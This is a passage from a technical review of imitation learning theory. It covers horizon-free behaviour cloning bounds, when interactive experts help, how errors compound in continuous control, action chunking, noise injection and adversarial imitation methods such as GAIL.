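### Why the tabular bound still has H²

The horizon-free guarantee and the tabular bound of |S|H²/n are both right. They differ in what the learner may assume about time.

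Because the tabular expert may act differently in the same state at different steps, the learner needs a separate rule for each step. With |A| possible actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic rules for one step and |A|^(|S|H) ways to choose a rule for each of H steps. The bound depends on the logarithm of this count, which grows from |S| log|A| to H|S| log|A| and so contributes one factor of H. The second factor comes from R, which equals H if each step can earn up to 1. Multiplying R by the logarithm and dividing by n gives |S|H² log|A|/n, which matches the tabular bound apart from log|A|.

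If the same rule applies throughout the episode, the first of these factors disappears:

| Policy class | Total reward at most 1 | Reward up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| One rule shared by all steps | \|S\| log\|A\|/n | \|S\|H log\|A\|/n |
| A separate rule for each step | \|S\|H log\|A\|/n | \|S\|H² log\|A\|/n |

Most practical policies belong in the top row because they use the same weights at every step, as lane-keeping networks and transformers do. So H² accurately describes a setting that practitioners rarely use.

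Even with shared weights, the theorem's bound can depend on the horizon H through the complexity of the policy class, log|Π|. Whether it does depends on the task. A robot that assembles a cabinet has more to learn than one that repeats a single motion for the same length of time, because each stage calls for different behaviour. A network that can represent all the stages has to be larger or more finely tuned, so log|Π| may rise with H.

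### What an interactive expert can add

When one rule is shared across time steps and the error ε is of order log|Π|/n, DAgger's guarantee of μHε becomes μH log|Π|/n. Under dense rewards, cloning with the log loss has a guarantee of H log|Π|/n and needs only demonstrations, so these guarantees show no benefit from the extra work DAgger requires of the expert.

Foster and colleagues also prove that for general policy classes no interactive method could do better in the worst case. Their lower bound needs only two states. In a simple version, each episode starts in a rare state with probability 1/n and in an ordinary state otherwise, and it stays in that state until the end. The expert always takes the same action in the rare state, and the learner earns 1 for each step there on which it matches that action. About 37% of the time, the rare state never appears in n episodes. The learner then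 has to guess the action, and a wrong guess loses H whenever the rare state comes up, so the expected loss is about 0.18H/n.

An interactive expert does not help, because the learner can ask only about states it reaches and none of its actions can bring about the rare state. The task is much more forgiving than the variant of CLIFF used to prove the tabular bound, since a wrong action loses only that step's reward. This makes μ = 1, the most favourable value for DAgger. The difficulty is that some states are rare for both the learner and the expert.

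The qualification "for general policy classes" is important. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, interaction keeps its advantage when mistakes are recoverable. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues showed in their 2021 follow-up that an interactive learner can then achieve a gap of order μ|S|H/n, while cloning remains at |S|H²/n. Interaction can also help when the learner can seek out an informative state. For example, suppose the expert never takes a certain side road, but its choice at the first junction there would reveal which of two rules it follows everywhere. Ordinary demonstrations would never include that junction, but a learner that drives there and asks the expert needs only one answer. Foster and colleagues allow for assumptions of this kind, and much of the later theoretical work has been on finding realistic ones.

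The claim is also about the worst case, and an interactive method can be no better than cloning in the worst case but still do better in most cases. The theorem removes the old reason for expecting interactive methods to always outperform cloning on long tasks.

### Experts who vary their choices

Human drivers don't do the same thing every time. When the expert is stochastic, choosing among actions at random, the learner has to match probabilities, which takes more data. The simplest guarantee becomes

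J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ R × √(log(|Π|/δ)/n)

plus a smaller term of the earlier kind, where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant". The horizon is still absent, but the square root is expensive. To halve the gap, the learner now needs four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

The slower rate is inherent to the problem. Suppose an expert takes a good route, with a return of 1, in 60% of runs and a bad route, with a return of 0, in the rest. With 100 demonstrations, the learner's estimate of that 60% is typically off by about 5 percentage points, so its average return differs from the expert's by about 0.05. Reducing the typical error to half a percentage point takes about 10,000 demonstrations.

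Foster and colleagues refine the bound by replacing R in the leading term with a quantity σ that measures how much the expert's random choices matter. At each step, they take the difference between the expected return after the action the expert chose and the average over the actions the expert might have chosen in that state. They square this difference, average it over the expert's runs, and add up the steps to get σ², which is never more than R². It is zero, which brings back the faster rate, if the expert is deterministic or picks at random between equally good actions, such as passing a tree on the left or on the right. The slow rate therefore applies to experts who sometimes choose a worse action over a better one.

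Rajaraman and colleagues had already analysed log-loss cloning for stochastic experts in 2020 and found that the gap shrinks at the faster rate of |S|H²/n, up to a logarithm. The two results are compatible because theirs is an average over possible datasets. In the example with two routes, the learner overestimates the 60% as often as it underestimates it, and when it overestimates it does better than the expert. These errors cancel when averaged over datasets, which doesn't help someone who has only one.

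The choice of loss matters most when the expert is stochastic. Minimising the number of disagreements then pushes the learner towards the expert's most common action in each state, whereas minimising the log loss pushes it to match how often the expert takes each action. If the policies are all deterministic and one of them fits every demonstration, both losses select the same policies.

### Walking, shooting and matching brackets

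Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the horizon. They recorded a neural network acting as the expert, then trained a second network from random weights on the recordings. Both networks had the same architecture, so the learner could represent the expert. They repeated this for different horizons and numbers of demonstrations, and scaled the rewards so that longer episodes did not offer a larger total. If errors compounded, the longer tasks should have needed more demonstrations to reach the same gap.

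On two control tasks, the imitation gap did not get worse as the horizon grew. One was Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks by applying continuous forces at its joints. The other was BeamRider, an Atari shooting game with a small set of discrete moves. The Walker2d result is more surprising because the theory is weakest for continuous actions.

The text-generation task used Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets. They are a sensible small-scale version of the problem, because one wrong bracket can spoil a long string. The results were less clean than on the control tasks and support the theory only loosely. A likely complication is that longer strings allow deeper nesting, which may make the expert's rule harder to learn. The theorem allows the gap to grow for that reason, but this makes the theorem harder to refute, because almost any growth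 with the horizon can be attributed to the policy class after the fact.

Larger language models provide a more practical test. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared cloning with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given them. This method resembles DAgger. They created each teacher by training a base model with RL and trained the students from the same base model, so the students could certainly represent the teacher.

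The tasks were Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and DeepScaleR. The base models had between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On all three tasks the cloned student matched its teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. On Countdown both kinds of student also came close to the teacher on problems unlike those in training, where one might expect a cloned model to be more fragile.

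These outputs are long by robotics standards, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of accumulating errors in them. The setup favoured cloning, though, because teacher and student started from identical weights and RL may not have moved the teacher very far. The student therefore had less to learn than a network trained from scratch. Sriraman and colleagues also point to published cases in which on-policy distillation beats cloning even though teacher and student share an architecture. They suspect that those teachers were noisy.

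### What the guarantee requires

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the result as horizon-free when the range of the total reward and the complexity of the policy class are controlled. The proof also relies on several other conditions, some of which robots and language models routinely fail to meet.

The learner's policy class has to contain the expert's policy, because the proof compares every candidate's likelihood with that of the expert's policy. If the class does not contain it, the learner can choose only the best of the imperfect candidates, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (the 2026 work that introduced OVI) describes follow-up research in which error amplification then returns.

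The demonstrations also have to come from the policy the learner is supposed to match. Maximum likelihood copies the expert's mistakes along with its correct actions. Sriraman and colleagues prove that once more than about one action in H is corrupted, where H is the horizon, the number of demonstrations needed to match the uncorrupted expert can grow exponentially with H.

Training has to find the policy that minimises the loss, or one close to it. Zhang and colleagues note that the theory covers how much data is needed but not how optimisation behaves. Block and colleagues saw performance swing during training, which suggests that training a deep network will not automatically find such a policy.

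The environment also has to stay the same. The argument that the expert's and the learner's trajectories coincide until the first disagreement depends on both being drawn from the same dynamics, P(s′ | s, a). The bound therefore does not cover test-time perturbations such as the gust of wind.

Finally, the learner has to be able to get close to the expert in Hellinger distance, which is hard when actions are continuous. A good learner picks exactly the expert's action nearly all the time when there are a few discrete actions, but almost never when the action is a continuous steering angle. Two deterministic policies whose steering angles differ by a hundredth of a degree in every state never produce the same trajectory, so D² = 1, the same as for a policy that drives into a ditch. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) points out that the bound then allows the loss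 of the whole return, though rounding the actions to a finite set of values makes learning in this sense possible again.

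## The view that continuous control makes errors grow exponentially

When actions are continuous, the horizon-free guarantee itself can fail, not just its proof. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems with smooth, stable dynamics and a smooth, deterministic expert, in which a learner's small errors still grow exponentially with the horizon H. If the learner has only the demonstrations and produces an ordinary smooth policy, neither changing the training loss nor inferring a reward prevents this growth.

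### Close everywhere, exact nowhere

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, the expert's action is an unknown curve over that range with a slope of at most 1, and the learner sees n exact points on the curve. Joining the points gives an estimate with a typical error of about 1/n, so 1,000 points bring it within about a thousandth. But the curve can bend a little between any two points, so the estimate can be slightly wrong at almost every state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in the worst case its expected rate of disagreement with the curve is 1, however large n is.

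With ε = 1, Ross and Bagnell's bound of H²ε exceeds the total return, so it is as useless here as Foster and colleagues' Hellinger bound. Rounding the actions does not fully solve the problem, because the rounding error can grow like any other error.

For continuous actions, the alternative is to let ε be the distance between the learner's action and the expert's on the states the expert visits, summed over the episode. Cloning can make ε small, but whether that is good enough depends on how a small error propagates through the system.

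### Stability with and without the expert

Control theorists write x for the state and u for the action, each a number or a list of numbers. They call a system incrementally stable if the effects of small differences die away. In the strong form that Simchowitz and colleagues use, any two runs of the system, one with states x and actions u and the other with x′ and u′, satisfy

‖x₍ₜ₊₁₎ − x′₍ₜ₊₁₎‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

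where the sum runs over steps k = 1 to t, C is at least 1, and ρ is between 0 and 1. A difference in the starting state fades by a factor of ρ per step, and so does the effect of each difference in the actions. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in every action can never move the state by more than 0.1.

A system is open-loop stable if this holds for the dynamics alone, with both sequences of actions fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable under a policy if the same condition holds when the policy chooses the actions and u and u′ are small changes added to them. A hanging pendulum is open-loop stable. A broom balanced on a hand is open-loop unstable, but a skilled enough hand makes it closed-loop stable.

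Stability under the expert has the same role as a small recoverability constant μ in discrete problems. If the expert takes over after a small mistake, the mistake soon stops mattering. At deployment, though, the learned policy chooses the actions. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors do not compound if the system is stable under the learned policy, because the imitation gap is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times ε, where L is the fastest rate at which the learned policy's action changes with the state. But stability under the learned policy does not follow from the other two kinds of stability.

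### A one-dimensional illustration

A simplified example, much easier than the one in the proof, shows how this can happen. Take the system

x′ = 0.9x + u

where x′ is now the next state. With no action, x shrinks by 10% per step. The expert plays u = −0.4x, which makes x halve at every step. Both the system alone and the system under the expert are stable.

Suppose every demonstration starts at x = 0. The expert does nothing, so x and the recorded action stay at zero. Any rule of the form u = kx fits this data perfectly, including u = +0.15x. A learner that picks u = +0.15x gets x′ = 1.05x, so any deviation from zero grows by 5% per step.

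| Steps | Growth of a deviation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6-fold |
| 50 | 11-fold |
| 100 | 130-fold |
| 200 | 17,000-fold |

A disturbance of 0.001 is still negligible after ten steps but reaches 0.13 after 100. The expert's skill is part of the problem, because an expert who never lets the state drift provides no examples of how to correct it.

However, this example is too easy, because the rule u = 0 also fits the data and leaves the system stable. A learner with a mild bias toward u = 0 would be safe, so the real proof needs a case where that bias doesn't help.

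### Two systems with identical demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues use a state with two coordinates, here called p and q, and two candidate systems. The learner does not know which of them it will act in. With the constants from the proof, the systems are:

| | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.25p + 0.375q + u_p | −0.375p + 0.5q + u_q |
| System 2 | −0.9375p + 0.375q + u_p | 0.5q + u_q |

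Both systems are stable without control input. System 1 is stable only because its coordinates restrain each other. A positive p pushes q down, and the lower q then pulls p back.

Each system has its own expert, which sends p to zero in one step and halves q. If the demonstrations start with p = 0, they are identical in both systems. In these demonstrations, the expert always plays u_p = −0.375q, which cancels the effect of q on p. The data don't show what either expert would do if p were not zero.

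A learner that copies this action also cancels the effect of q on p, which kept system 1 stable, so it now has to control p itself. Near the origin, any smooth policy that fits the data looks like u_p = ap − 0.375q, for some number a that the data don't determine. This multiplies p at each step by 1.25 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.9375 in system 2. p shrinks in both systems only if both multipliers lie between −1 and 1, which is impossible because they differ by 2.1875. At best, with a ≈ −0.16, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.09 per step, or about 7,800-fold in 100 steps. Copying the wrong system's expert makes it grow by a factor of 2.19 per step.

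Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not be imitation, because it disagrees with the expert's recorded actions.

The proof also needs an initial error that moves p away from zero. A linear policy can be learned exactly from a few noiseless examples, and the learner would then never stray from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the episodes in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that no finite dataset fully determines. The learner gets this first action slightly wrong, and the error becomes the initial value of p. The expert lands exactly at zero, so these demonstrations don't show how to recover either.

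### What the theorems cover

The results depend on which systems are stable and what the demonstrations look like. All of them concern the worst case within a family of problems.

| Setting | Learned policies covered | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stable alone and under the expert | Smooth, no memory, same noise in every state | At least of order 1.05ᴴε, up to a cap |
| Stable under the expert but not necessarily alone | All | At least of order 2ᴴε, up to a cap |
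| Stable under the expert, with well-spread demonstrations | Smooth and deterministic | At most of order Hε, plus a remainder for poorly covered states |

In the first row, ε is an error that cloning can achieve on the expert's states, so imitation is hard even though the supervised-learning problem is not. The cap is of order 1/(ML²), where M limits how sharply the learned policy can bend. The cap allows for a learner that changes its behaviour abruptly just off the demonstrated states. A second theorem shows that the damage occurs with at least a constant probability, so it is not limited to rare accidents.

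If ε falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, a task 100 steps longer needs about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep the same guarantee.

The theorem restricts the learned policy but not how it is trained, so it covers inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that never interacts with the environment. It even covers offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset, when the algorithm knows the true reward. Knowing the reward does not help if the learner cannot work out which way p will move. The theorem does not cover GAIL or other methods that run the learner's policy during training.

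Interaction helps here because it gives information about the dynamics. A single step from a state with p ≠ 0, or a single expert label for such a state, would show which system the learner is in. These mistakes are recoverable, like those in LOOP. If the dynamics were known, the learner could also consider only policies that keep the system stable, although finding one might take a lot of computation.

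The second row of the table gives a harsher result, for dynamics that may be unstable by themselves. Its bound applies to every algorithm that has only the demonstrations, including those that produce random, abrupt or history-dependent policies. With growth of 2ᴴ, an error of one part in a million can become large within 20 steps. However, the theorem requires a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for a horizon of 100. In their slides *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie describe unstable systems as a real concern in aeronautics but much less of one in robotic manipulation.

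The missing condition, shown in the third row, is that the demonstrations are well-spread. This means the expert's states cover a region of the state space fairly evenly, with no direction left out and few states near the region's edge. A smooth policy that matches the expert throughout such a region also has to match how the expert's action changes with the state. In the one-dimensional example, seeing the expert play −0.04 at x = 0.1 would be enough to rule out u = +0.15x. The usual definition of coverage requires only that the data include the states the expert visits, which is always true of the expert's own demonstrations, whether or not they are well-spread.

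### Policies that escape the first theorem

The first theorem applies only to policies that are smooth, have no memory and add the same noise in every state. Dropping any one of these restrictions can be enough. Take the system x′ = ±1.5x + u, where the learner does not know the sign. No smooth policy of the restricted kind can stabilise it for both signs, but several odd-looking ones can:

- A policy can alternate between u = 1.5x and u = −1.5x. One of the two cancels x exactly, so the state reaches zero within two steps and stays there.
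- A policy with memory can watch one step, work out the sign, and cancel x from then on.
- A policy can toss a coin between the same two actions at every step. The chance that x is still not zero after t steps is 2⁻ᵗ, although in those rare cases x has grown 3ᵗ-fold.
- A deterministic policy can choose between the two actions according to the size of x, switching back and forth across ever narrower bands around zero. This works without memory or chance, but the policy is extremely jagged near zero.

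Nobody would deploy most of these policies, but two popular techniques in robotics share some of their properties. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can be more random in some states than in others. A policy that executes actions in chunks depends on a state from several steps earlier. Roboticists usually justify diffusion policies on the grounds that people do the same task in different ways. Simchowitz and colleagues' argument suggests that diffusion policies may help even when the expert always does the same thing.

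A weaker version of the theorem still holds for a broader class of random policies with smooth average behaviour. Errors grow exponentially at first, then the gap shrinks more slowly than ε as data accumulate. The damage then comes from rare, large failures like those of the coin-tossing policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested these ideas in a four-dimensional simulation of system 1 with slightly milder constants. They trained small networks on 8,192 demonstrations, ran them for up to 32 steps, and measured the largest deviation in the direction that the expert holds at zero. With plain cloning and a squared loss, errors clearly compounded. The policy's deviations when acting grew during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further.

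Random actions and no action both did better than every learned policy. They caused larger deviations at first, but these did not build up, because the system is stable when left alone. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, since only the learned feedback could have destabilised the system. However, Simchowitz and colleagues designed this system to be difficult, so the result does not show how often such systems occur.

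### Executing actions in chunks

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, a follow-up that Pfrommer and Simchowitz co-wrote, proves that two common practices can remedy compounding errors. Action chunking is the remedy for systems that are stable by themselves. While a chunk is running, the policy does not react to the state, so it cannot amplify an error, and the system's own stability has time to shrink the error.

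In the one-dimensional example, suppose the learner still has the wrong gain of +0.15 but expects x to halve at each step, as it does under the expert. From a deviation x it then plans the actions 0.15x, 0.075x, 0.0375x and so on. If it replans after every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.05 each time. If it executes two actions before replanning, the factor is 1.02 over the two steps. With three actions it falls to 0.96, and with four to 0.88. Over 100 steps, replanning every four steps reduces the deviation to about 4% of its initial size, whereas replanning at every step increases it 130-fold, although the learner has the same wrong gain and expectation in both cases.

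The general theorem has three main conditions. The true dynamics must be open-loop stable. The policies must not change their actions too steeply with the state. The learned chunks must also be what some policy would produce in some imagined system that it keeps stable, as in the example, where the learner expected x to halve. The imagined system need not resemble the real one. The learner then has to execute chunks longer than

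log(K) / log(1/ρ)

steps, where K is a polynomial in L and C. Under these conditions, the learner's total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is at most a constant times its squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on H. Because of the logarithm, fairly short chunks can be enough. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action gives no protection.

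The experiments fit this account. One used a simulated robot arm on a precise tool-hanging task, with a deterministic trained policy as the expert and full access to the state. This ruled out two of the usual explanations for why chunking helps, hidden information and variety in human behaviour. Executing somewhat longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, up to a point, while predicting further ahead mattered much less. The policy commanded target positions, and a fast low-level controller kept the arm close to them, so the system the policy controlled was open-loop stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking severely reduced performance.

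Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give a competing theory that does not assume errors fade. They assume only that a difference in the state or the action changes the next state by no more than its own size, and that a difference in the state changes the policy's action by no more than its own size. If the state is off by e, the next action can also be off by e, so the deviation can double at every step. The worst-case loss over H steps is therefore of order 2ᴴε. With chunks of k actions, every action in a chunk can be off by e, and the deviation grows by a factor of at most k + 1 per chunk. The worst-case loss is then of order (k + 1)^(H/k) × ε. For H = 100 and k = 10, the growth factor is about 26 billion instead of about 10³⁰.

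That is a large improvement, but the growth is still exponential unless the chunks grow with the horizon. Lazzati and colleagues also prove the same bound for a delayed policy, which picks a new action at every step but bases it on the observation from k steps earlier. On this theory, chunking helps because older observations contain less accumulated error, not because the policy makes fewer decisions. They also note that if each action is a target position that the robot reaches almost at once, the loss grows only as H²ε for single actions and H²ε/k for chunks. Exponential growth may therefore not be a problem for many robot arms.

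In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested on 12 simulated manipulation tasks whether errors fade during a chunk, by slightly changing one recorded action, replaying the rest unchanged, and tracking the deviation for 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the deviation clearly shrank at a rate that would at least halve it over those steps, and as unstable if it clearly grew at a rate that would at least double it. On each task, at most 5.5% of the demonstrated states were stable, between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest were neither.

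This is a problem for the chunking theorem, whose stability condition seems to hold in few of the states where chunking is used. But the errors did not grow exponentially for long either. They typically rose in the first few steps and then levelled off, so that with a window of only eight steps, between 40% and 85% of the same states counted as unstable. This is plausibly because a robot that moves a centimetre too far and then replays its remaining movements ends up about a centimetre off. Chunking may therefore help on these tasks mainly by stopping a bad policy from making an error worse, while the dynamics do little to reduce the error.

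### Adding noise while the expert acts

Chunking is unreliable when the dynamics are unstable, and the second row of the table shows that no other change to the learner is enough in the worst case, so the demonstrations have to change. Pomerleau changed them in software by shifting ALVINN's camera images to make the van appear off course. Noise injection changes them physically by disturbing the system while the expert is in control. DART, a well-known version that Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, shapes the noise to resemble the learner's errors and updates it over several rounds.

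*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* shows that a simpler recipe works:

1. Record some of the demonstrations, for instance half, in the normal way.
2. In the others, add a small random nudge to each action as the system executes it.
3. In both cases, record the action the expert intended, without the nudge.
4. Train a policy on all of the demonstrations by ordinary cloning.

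In the one-dimensional example, a nudge moves the state to x = 0.1 and the expert responds with −0.04, so the data now contain the gain that was missing. The noise does not need any special shape, because it enters the system through the actions, as the learner's mistakes will, and so spreads the states most in the directions where those mistakes grow most.

The guarantee requires smooth dynamics, a smooth expert and learner, and a system that is stable under the expert, though not necessarily by itself. The learner's total squared deviation is then at most of order H/σ² times its squared error on the mixed demonstrations, where σ is the size of the nudges, so errors no longer grow exponentially. The nudges can be as large as the smoothness of the problem allows.

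The undisturbed demonstrations are included because a learner trained only on disturbed runs can match the expert on all of them and still be wrong on the expert's normal path. In a system with many dimensions, random nudges almost always leave the state some distance from that path.

On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated human figure, this method did about as well as DAgger and DART, though it needed only one round of data collection where they used five, and it never ran the learner's policy. Larger disturbances worked better, within limits. Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one ruined the policy. The proportion of undisturbed demonstrations made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

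These experts were trained networks that tolerate nudges. Nudges might bother a person operating a robot, and could spoil delicate work. Noise injection also combines poorly with long chunks, because a chunk recorded during a disturbed run contains the expert's responses to nudges that had not yet happened when the chunk began, and those responses are effectively random to the learner. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* reports an exploratory test with a scripted expert that used memory. Noise injection raised success rates at some settings, but there was no clear sign that it let policies work with shorter chunks. The result is hard to interpret because the theory assumes an expert that reacts only to the current state.

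### How common the worst case is

The main evidence against this view is Foster and colleagues' experiment with Walker2d, in which the imitation gap did not grow with the horizon even though the actions were continuous forces. A walking figure falls over without control, so the harsher theorem might apply to this kind of system. The result is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that exponential growth occurs in some such systems. But the experiment shows that continuous actions and unstable dynamics are not enough to make errors grow exponentially.

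The Hellinger argument cannot explain that success if the expert is deterministic. The theorem on well-spread demonstrations may explain it better. A walking figure sways with every step, so its demonstrations probably contain many small deviations and the expert's corrections for them, unlike the demonstrations of an expert that holds the state at exactly zero. The noise experiments on HalfCheetah support this explanation, because performance improved when the demonstrated states were more spread out, while the task, the expert and the type of network stayed the same. However, all of those runs lasted 300 steps, so they show that missing recovery data hurts performance but not whether the loss grows exponentially with the horizon or much more slowly.

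Exponential growth is therefore better treated as a risk to check for than as a prediction about robots in general. One way to check is to nudge the learned policy and see whether the error grows. When Goyal did this with policies that replanned at every step, only between 3 and 88 of the tested states per task showed a clearly shrinking error. Replanning often prevented the clear growth seen when the arm replayed fixed actions, but it rarely brought the arm back to its original course.

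## The view that a learned reward plus reinforcement learning prevents compounding

Simchowitz and colleagues' theorems concern learners that have only demonstrations, so they do not cover IRL followed by RL, in which the learner also practises. Ho and Ermon claim that compounding error affects methods that fit one decision at a time but "is not an issue" for IRL, because a learned reward ranks entire trajectories. Their argument fairly describes how this approach detects mistakes, but it leaves out how hard it can be to train a policy that stops making them.

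### Matching where the policy goes

The occupancy ρ_π(s, a) is the average number of times per episode that policy π is in state s and takes action a. It determines the expected return, because

J(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) × r(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. A learner with the same occupancy as the expert therefore earns the same return under any reward, even one that nobody has written down. GAIL tries to match the expert's occupancy by solving

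min over π, max over D: E_π*[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ × entropy(π)

Here E_π* is an average over the expert's recorded pairs, and E_π is an average over the pairs the learner produces when it runs. The last term favours policies that choose actions more randomly. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task but one.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_π*/(ρ_π* + ρ_π). If the expert produces a state–action pair nine times as often as the learner, D = 0.9 and the learner gets a high reward for producing it. On the verge, where the expert never goes, D = 0 and the reward is zero. With this discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero only when they are identical.

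The occupancy of a state-action pair (s, a) is the expected number of visits to s multiplied by π(a | s). Cloning compares only the learner's and expert's action probabilities, and only in states the expert visited. The expected number of visits depends on everything the policy did earlier. Suppose the van pulls to the right ten seconds into each forty-second drive and then stays on the verge. On the expert's states, it makes one mistake in 1,000 steps, but its occupancy differs from the expert's for the last 750 steps.

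Ho and Ermon also explain how this relates to IRL. Finding the most random policy whose occupancy equals the expert's for every state-action pair is a constrained optimisation problem, and each equality has a multiplier that acts as a penalty for violating it. The right multipliers form a cost function that IRL could have inferred, and RL on those costs recovers the matching policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still introduces GAIL this way, as equivalent to IRL followed by RL.

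Exact matching would work poorly with limited data, because the learner could never produce a state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. GAIL therefore penalises differences smoothly and relies on the discriminator network to treat similar pairs alike.

When the policy's occupancy matches the expert's, D is 0.5 everywhere and every state-action pair earns the same reward of about 0.69, so the final discriminator contains no information about the task. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as IRL. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that GAIL's rewards may not correspond to any true reward, although they are good enough to match the expert's occupancy.

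### Comparing rewards and comparing values

Swamy and colleagues treat imitation as a game between a learner and a critic. The critic searches for a function whose average, which they call a moment, differs between the learner and the expert. How fast the imitation gap grows with the horizon depends on whether the critic compares rewards on the learner's own rollouts or action values on the expert's recorded states.

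In the reward version, the critic may choose any function f from a class that contains the true reward, with values between 0 and 1. The true reward is one of its options, so

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ max over f of (E_π*[Σ f(s, a)] − E_π[Σ f(s, a)])

where each sum runs over an episode. Let ε_R be the largest difference per step that the critic can find. Over H steps the gap is at most

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ Hε_R

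Computing E_π requires running the learner. GAIL plays a closely related game.

The version that works offline compares action values. Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the learner's policy π.

The derivation is the same as for DAgger's bound, but with the roles of learner and expert reversed. The learner starts out making all H decisions, and the expert takes them over one at a time, beginning with the first. Each change replaces the learner's action with the expert's in a state the expert has reached, so the expected return changes by the average of Q^π(s, expert's action) − Q^π(s, learner's action). The H changes add up to exactly J(π*) − J(π).

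Every state in this calculation comes from the expert, so the demonstrations suffice. But the learner never runs, so nobody knows Q^π, and the critic has to consider every value function the learner might have. These functions range up to H, since one action can decide the whole remaining return. Write Q^π as H × f, with f between 0 and 1, and let ε_Q be the largest difference per step that the critic can find in f. Then

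J(π*) − J(π) ≤ H × H × ε_Q = H²ε_Q

Swamy and colleagues classify cloning as a method of this second kind. They show that neither bound can be improved in general.

### Two measurements of the same fall

ε_R and ε_Q measure different things, so comparing Hε with H²ε does not establish that reward matching is better by a factor of H. For example, if H = 1,000 on CLIFF and the learner falls on the first step in 10% of runs but otherwise acts perfectly, its expected loss is 100.

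| | Reward matching on rollouts | Value matching offline |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic compares | All 1,000 steps of each run | The learner's choices in the expert's states |
| Where a difference appears | On every step, in 10% of runs | On the first step only |
| Error per step | ε_R = 0.1 | ε_Q = 0.0001 |
| Bound on the loss | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 | 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100 |

The bounds agree because they describe the same policy. Reward matching gives a better guarantee than behavioural cloning only if training reaches the same numerical error. An ε_R of 0.0001 would require the learner to fall in one run in 10,000 instead of one in ten.

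The main advantage of rollouts is that the training error reflects how much damage a mistake causes. The offline critic counts a fall once, at the edge of the cliff, and a training procedure may treat an average error of 0.0001 as negligible. A critic that compares rollouts also gives a low reward to each of the 999 steps at the bottom, where the expert never went. RL adds up these rewards and attributes the total to the action that caused the fall. Only a few unfamiliar steps follow a recoverable slip, so its penalty is small.

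Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, derive the same two rates differently. They discount future rewards by a factor γ per step, which makes 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. The gap in return grows with the square of this horizon for cloning and in proportion to it for GAIL, but the error is a difference between action probabilities for cloning and between occupancies for GAIL. They explicitly do not claim that GAIL is better overall. They also find that a simple discriminator generalises better from limited data, but a richer one is needed to detect all the differences that affect the return.

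The comparison also takes cloning's error as given, but Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the log loss already achieves linear growth with the horizon when one policy class, shared across time steps, contains the expert. Reward matching has a clearer theoretical advantage when the learner cannot copy the expert exactly and must choose which mistakes to make.

### One demonstration of 1,000 steps

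Rates in ε say little about how many demonstrations a method needs, and the most striking results for adversarial imitation use only one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, compared cloning with a relative of GAIL on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. Their method minimises the total absolute difference between the learner's and the expert's frequencies of state-action pairs. With a single demonstration, the average imitation gaps over five runs were:

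| Horizon H | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

A negative gap means the learner slightly outperformed the expert. Cloning did at least as well over 100 steps, but its loss then grew quickly, while the adversarial method's loss stayed close to zero.

To explain this, Xu and colleagues study an idealised version of such tasks in which each state is either good or bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and can lead to any good state, but never to a bad one. Any other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state, from which there is no way out.

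Their smallest example has two good states, A and B, one bad state and two steps. An episode starts in A or B with equal probability, and the expert's action leads to A or B with equal probability. One of the two demonstrations goes from A to A and the other from A to B, so neither shows what the expert does in B at the first step.

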